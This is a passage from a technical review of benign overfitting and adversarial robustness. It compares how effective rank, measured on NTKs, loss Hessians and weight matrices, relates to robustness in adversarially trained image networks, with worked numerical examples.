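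In the Gaussian example with one long direction, r_0 is 2, while r_1 and R_1 are both 10,000. With 1,000 examples and a multiple of 1, k* is 1, so k*/n is 0.001 and n/R_1 is 0.1. If the labels are coin flips, the exact fit with the smallest weights has an expected squared error on new inputs about 11% above the best possible. Judging by the ordinary effective rank, which is 200, there would seem to be too few directions to absorb the noise in 1,000 examples.

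Leaving out the large eigenvalues makes a big difference. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) proves that changing the covariance in k directions, by any amount, shifts the variance of the fit by at most 3k/n. Multiplying the long direction's eigenvalue by a million lowers the effective rank from 200 to almost exactly 1 but changes the variance by at most 0.003. Conversely, in another example from the paper, two covariance matrices are almost identical in every direction, but the variance vanishes for one and settles at about 0.17 times the noise variance for the other.

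Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that with this kind of overfitting, the ordinary error of the smallest-weight fit can vanish as n grows while its error under attack grows without limit. This happens for any fixed attack size, even if the true function is robust, unless the noise is very small.

The reason is the length of the weight vector, which is the Lipschitz constant of a linear function. Hao and Zhang show that the expected squared length is at least of order nσ² divided by the total variance in the tail. In the example this is 1,000/0.5 = 2,000. A more exact calculation gives about 2,200, which corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of about 47. An attacker who moves an input by 0.05, a twentieth of its typical length, can shift the prediction by more than 2, the distance between the labels −1 and +1. This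 attack raises the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise from about 0.11 to between 5.7 and 11.3.

This fit also lets us compare the candidates for D with a known answer, because no exact linear fit has a smaller Lipschitz constant. With n = 1,000 and p = 10,001, the formula √(nD/p) gives:

| Value used for D | √(nD/p) |
|---|---|
| Largest-eigenvalue effective rank, 2 | 0.45 |
| Effective rank, 200 | 4.5 |
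| Limit for thin slices, 20,000 | 45 |
| Actual Lipschitz constant of the fit | 47 |

The limit for thin slices is 1/λ₂, which equals r_1 divided by the tail's total variance. So an effective rank gives nearly the right answer here, provided it is computed on the tail and combined with the tail's scale. The close agreement is partly luck, because the formula leaves out constants and 1,000 examples are far too few for the slicing theorem to apply.

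Hao and Zhang attribute the damage to noise. Without noise, the smallest-weight fit is a projection of the true weight vector, so it cannot be longer than the true one. With noise, penalizing large weights shortens the fit but does not always solve the problem. If the eigenvalues and the true weights both decay slowly enough, every penalty either makes the ordinary error much worse than without a penalty or leaves the error under attack unbounded. If either decays quickly, a model that uses only the first few directions can be both accurate and robust.

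They present these results as evidence against the idea that larger models are more robust. The results do not contradict the law, which is only that a smooth fit needs many parameters. A linear model has d parameters, one per input dimension, so it can never have nd.

Hao and Zhang also extend the result to the NTK version of very wide two-layer networks. Their conditions concern the effective ranks of the input covariance, so we could not check them using the effective rank of the NTK matrix. These networks have far more than nd parameters and still become vulnerable, unlike the even-activation models that Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli studied. The activation may explain the difference, since Hao and Zhang use ReLU, which is not even.

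These proofs cover only particular ways of fitting the data, so another exact fit might do better. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, derived a limit that applies to every exact fit when the inputs are spread over a cube of fixed dimension. An attacker can move a new input onto a nearby training point, where the function must reproduce that point's noise. The extra error is therefore at least on the order of the largest squared noise value among the training points within reach. With standard normal noise, the largest noise value typically has a magnitude of about 2.7 when 100 points are in reach and about 4 when 10,000 are. Collecting more data makes an exact fit less robust, and adding parameters cannot prevent this.

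## Effective rank measured in adversarially trained networks

Loo and colleagues made their remark about dataset complexity after measuring working image classifiers. Several other groups have measured effective rank or a related measure in networks trained to resist attacks. The results seem contradictory, partly because the groups trained their networks for different lengths of time and studied different matrices.

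### A higher effective rank within 100 epochs

Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. Training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. Some networks trained on unaltered images and others on images that PGD had altered by up to 4/255 per pixel. A third group switched from unaltered to altered images after 50 epochs.

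They computed the empirical NTK on 500 training images, split equally among the classes. They then averaged the matrices for the different output scores and computed the effective rank of the result. Joining the scores' gradients into one long vector would give the same effective rank.

Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel changed rapidly and was close to its final form within 30 epochs. Adversarial training produced a different kernel with a higher effective rank. Loo and colleagues plot this result without quoting values, so the finding is only that the rank is higher, not by how much. They repeated their experiments with shifts of up to 8/255 and reported that the results held, although the adversarially trained kernel took longer to settle.

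The ordinary and robust networks in this experiment had the same number of parameters. Adversarial training changed how evenly their gradients spread over different directions. The experiment did not test whether a smaller or larger network would have done better, so it does not establish that robust networks need more parameters because their kernels are more complex.

### Robustness from the kernel alone

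Loo and colleagues also tested how much of a network's robustness comes from its kernel. They froze the kernel at a chosen epoch and discarded the network's own predictions. The new classifier's output for an image is the inner product of that image's parameter gradient with a vector of new weights, one per network parameter, all initially zero.

For example, the two-parameter network used earlier to introduce the NTK outputs 4 at x = 1 and 8 at x = 3, and its gradients there are (2, 2) and (4, 2). If training sets the new weights to 0.1 and −0.1, the new classifier outputs the dot products of these weights with the gradients, which are 0 and 0.2. It does not use the original outputs of 4 and 8.

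On CIFAR-10, the new classifiers had the following robust accuracy against shifts of up to 4/255:

| Frozen kernel | New weights trained on unaltered images | New weights trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| After ordinary training | 41.4% | 76.2% |
| After adversarial training | 55.5% | 57.5% |

A classifier can get robustness from the kernel of an adversarially trained network, even if its own weights were never fitted to attacked images. A classifier built this way reached 55.5% accuracy on attacked images, slightly better than the network's 51.8%. On CIFAR-100, the classifier reached 27.4% and the network 24.4%.

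The last column makes it hard to treat a high effective rank as a sign of robustness, because the best result came from the ordinary network's kernel, which had the lower effective rank of the two trained kernels. All the classifiers in the table have the same number of adjustable weights, so capacity can't explain the difference.

These accuracies may be too high. PGD was designed to fool ordinary networks, and Loo and colleagues caution that nobody has established how well it works against classifiers with a frozen kernel. A stronger attack could lower some figures in the table more than others.

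### The gap closes in longer training

In their 2023 study of adversarial training, Li and colleagues measured effective rank in nearly the same way, also using ResNet-18, the two CIFAR datasets, 500 images and a kernel averaged over classes. But they followed a standard adversarial training schedule of 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

The experiments compared ordinary training with three kinds of adversarial training, each with perturbations of up to 8/255. The first used a one-step attack and the second used ten-step PGD. The third, called TE, also used PGD but avoided the drop in robust test accuracy that often occurs late in adversarial training.

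On CIFAR-10, effective rank rose quickly in the first ten epochs, stayed steady until epoch 100, and rose again after the learning rate fell. Until epoch 100, the robust networks had higher values than the ordinary network, as in Loo and colleagues' experiment. After the learning rate fell, the values were similar for ordinary, one-step and PGD training, and lower for TE.

Only the PGD and TE networks were robust in the end. One-step training suffers from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network suddenly loses its robustness on test images. So one robust network had about the same effective rank as two non-robust networks, while the two robust networks had different effective ranks. Li and colleagues concluded that effective rank does not reflect robustness, and they found the same after adding TRADES, another common form of adversarial training.

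The two studies differ in several ways, but most of the differences can't explain the disagreement:

- The attack radius is not the cause, because Li and colleagues found the early gap at 8/255 too.
- The starting weights probably aren't either. Li and colleagues compared Gaussian and uniform starting weights and found that the kernels went through similar changes, although they ended up different from each other.
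- The choice of inputs doesn't seem to matter. Li and colleagues computed the kernel both on clean images and on attacked ones, and described the same rise, plateau and second rise for both.

This leaves the longer training and the lower learning rate as possible explanations. Li and colleagues changed both together, so we can't be sure which one closed the gap, but the gap closed after the learning rate fell.

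Li and colleagues reproduced Loo and colleagues' measurement for the period that both studies cover, but their results contradict the general claim that robust networks have kernels of higher effective rank. Their curves for a single architecture would be weak evidence for a new law, but a few clear exceptions are enough to refute one.

Another of their experiments suggests that the early gap isn't necessary. They trained a network on unaltered images for the first 100 epochs, half of its training, and switched to TE for the rest. It reached 54.2% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 55.2% for a network trained with TE throughout, and took 64% as long to train.

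Li and colleagues also report that all the training methods reached the same kernel in the early stage. This seems to conflict with the gap in effective rank, but they judged sameness by a distance that gives little weight to small eigenvalues:

distance = 1 − Tr(K₁K₂)/(‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where Tr(K₁K₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Take the earlier example of 500 points with mutual similarity 0.5, which has an effective rank of 44. Compare it with 500 identical points, which have an effective rank of 1. The distance between the two kernel matrices is only 0.001. Two kernels can therefore be almost the same by this measure and still have very different effective ranks.

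Another measure used by Li and colleagues, kernel specialisation, did follow robustness. Unlike effective rank, it uses the labels, comparing how well each class's own kernel aligns with that class's labels against the average alignment of all the class kernels. A value of 1 means that a class's kernel is no better aligned with its own labels than the others are. Networks with values near 1 on attacked images were more robust, but the relationship disappeared when the measure was computed on clean images.

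### Concentration on the largest eigenvalues

Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked its empirical NTK on one batch of 250 images. They measured what share of the sum of the kernel's squared eigenvalues came from the 20 largest. This share was significantly larger under adversarial training with PGD than under ordinary training. They interpreted this as the network coming to depend more on its robust features, since those mostly correspond to large eigenvalues.

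A more concentrated spectrum can still have a higher effective rank, so this result need not contradict the two NTK studies above. Squaring the eigenvalues makes the many small ones almost negligible, but they still contribute to the entropy that determines effective rank. For example, if a kernel matrix for 250 images has 40 equal nonzero eigenvalues, its effective rank is 40 and the top 20 eigenvalues account for half of the sum of squares. If instead one eigenvalue makes up 40% of the eigenvalue sum and the other 249 share the rest equally, the top 20 account for 99% of the sum of squares, but the effective rank is about 54.

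Tsilivis and Kempe also trained their networks differently, with a fixed learning rate and no data augmentation, so the networks never went through the stage in which Li and colleagues saw the gap close. The result depends on the attack used in training, too. On MNIST, one-step adversarial training made the spectrum less concentrated than ordinary training did, which Tsilivis and Kempe think is related to catastrophic overfitting.

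Huang and colleagues found a small increase in effective rank instead. They trained networks that select a few input features on ColoredMNIST, a set of digits whose colours are misleadingly linked to their labels. On the same clean inputs, the participation ratio of the empirical NTK was 7.07 after ordinary training and 8.05 after training with adversarial perturbations. The largest eigenvalue's share of the trace fell from 34.3% to 31.0%, so the largest-eigenvalue effective rank rose from about 2.9 to 3.2.

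Their theory describes when a small change to the kernel matrix raises the participation ratio. If the matrix K changes in proportion to a matrix E, the ratio rises when

Tr(E)/Tr(K) > Tr(KE)/‖K‖².

For a matrix with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the squared eigenvalues sum to 82. If E adds 1 unit along the smaller direction, the left side of the condition is 1/10 and the right side is 1/82, so the participation ratio rises. If E adds the unit along the larger direction, the right side becomes 9/82, or about 0.11, and the ratio falls. The condition determines which changes even out the spectrum, but it does not imply that an adversarial perturbation will cause such a change.

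Huang and colleagues caution that comparing two trained networks doesn't verify the condition, which covers only very small changes. They also measured robustness differently, using accuracy on test images in which colour was no longer a reliable clue. This accuracy rose from 47.3% to 51.7%, but they did not report accuracy under attack for these networks.

### The loss Hessian

Other studies found that robust networks have a lower effective dimension, but they measured the Hessian of the loss. This matrix describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and it has one row and one column per parameter. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, computed its effective dimensionality,

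Σ λ_i/(λ_i + z),

where the λ_i are the Hessian's eigenvalues on test data and z is a positive constant. This is the formula for the degrees of freedom of kernel ridge regression, applied to a different matrix.

In tests of several kinds of adversarial training on one ResNet and two wider variants, nearly all lowered the effective dimensionality compared with ordinary training. Perturbing the weights as well as the inputs during training reduced it by 19% to 24% on average, and adding extra data brought the reduction to between 29% and 31%. With outliers removed, a drop of 10 in effective dimensionality went with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in relative robustness (accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy).

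This is compatible with a higher effective rank for the NTK for two reasons. The first is that effective dimensionality depends on the overall scale of the eigenvalues as well as their relative sizes. With z = 1, eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give an effective dimensionality of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Dividing both eigenvalues by ten reduces it to about 0.56 but leaves the effective rank at 1.38. A network can therefore have a lower effective dimensionality just because its loss surface is flatter overall.

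The second reason is that the Hessian weights the data by the network's predictions. For a two-class network trained with cross-entropy, the main part of the Hessian uses the same parameter gradients as the NTK but weights each image by q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of one class. The weight is 0.25 for an image with q = 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with q = 0.99. The rest of the Hessian depends directly on the labels.

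Huang and colleagues measured the Hessian and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in the same pair of networks. With adversarial perturbations, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue fell from 14.1 to 10.1 and the sum of its eigenvalues fell from 50.1 to 42.7, while the NTK's participation ratio rose.

Khachaturov and Mullins describe effective dimensionality as a joint measure of the architecture and the dataset. In most model families, it fell as the number of parameters grew, even when the models were trained on the same dataset, such as CIFAR-10. It therefore can't measure the complexity of the dataset alone.

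### Weight matrices

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training lowered the effective rank of some weight matrices. They defined effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For singular values of 3 and 1, their definition gives 4/√10, or about 1.26, whereas Roy and Vetterli's formula gives 1.75.

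The effect was clearest in the first layer of a small MNIST network, which connects 784 pixels to 20 hidden units. Under the paper's definition, the effective rank of this layer's weight matrix can't exceed √20, or about 4.5. The effect was weaker in a convolutional network trained on images of clothing.

Penalising weights that were not low-rank and sparse also made the networks considerably harder to fool, though not as much as adversarial training did. A low-rank first layer responds to changes in only a few input directions, so an attacker has fewer useful changes to choose from.

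A low-rank weight matrix can coexist with an NTK of high effective rank. Consider a network without activation functions that multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W and then takes the inner product with a vector a. Its gradients with respect to W and a give the kernel

k(x, x′) = ‖a‖² x·x′ + (Wx)·(Wx′).

Suppose the data are three perpendicular points of length 1, a has length 1, and W keeps only the component along the first point. Then W has an effective rank of 1. The kernel matrix has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 1, so its effective rank is about 2.83. The kernel matrix's effective rank is higher because the first term of the kernel contains every direction in the data, whatever the rank of W.

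Low rank doesn't reliably make networks robust, either. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) reports that networks built from low-rank weight matrices can be less robust than the full networks they replace. Training them to match the full network's accuracy with fewer parameters makes some singular values very large, so small changes to the input can grow as they pass through the layers.

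In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found a higher effective rank in the more robust of two networks, though by robustness they meant staying accurate on an old task while memorising new data. Both networks were small transformers that had learned addition modulo 67 from the same examples, with 100% test accuracy and the same overall weight size. One came from ordinary training and the other from a method that samples the most common kinds of solution. After memorising random data, the ordinarily trained network fell to about 75% accuracy on addition and the sampled network to about 95%.

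Before the new data arrived, one of the attention matrices had an effective rank of 2.2 in the first network and 96.8 in the second. The dataset, architecture and test accuracy were the same for both networks, so the dataset can't explain the difference. The effective rank of a weight matrix describes one of many possible solutions to the task.

### The same data and the same capacity

The NTK depends on the data more directly, because each of its rows belongs to an image, but the same objection applies to using its effective rank to measure the dataset. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the effective rank for CIFAR-10 rose, levelled off and rose again at epoch 100, and it depended on the training method. The images were the same throughout, so these differences came from the kernel, which assigned different similarities to them.

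Each NTK study compared training methods within one architecture per dataset, so the number of parameters stayed fixed and none of the studies could show whether a kernel with a higher effective rank needs a larger network. We also have to train a robust network before we can measure the effective rank of its NTK, which makes the measure awkward for choosing the network's size.

Khachaturov and Mullins varied model size and measured both robustness and effective dimensionality, which they computed from the Hessian. Larger models were usually more robust within a family, but size was a poor predictor of robustness across families. Effective dimensionality generally fell as size increased, but not clearly for ResNets on ImageNet or VGG models on the CIFAR datasets. Jha and Reagen varied the width of language models and measured the effective rank of their activations, but they did not study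 attacks. None of these studies adversarially trained networks of several sizes and measured the effective rank of their NTKs, so they did not test how that rank relates to the capacity needed for robustness.
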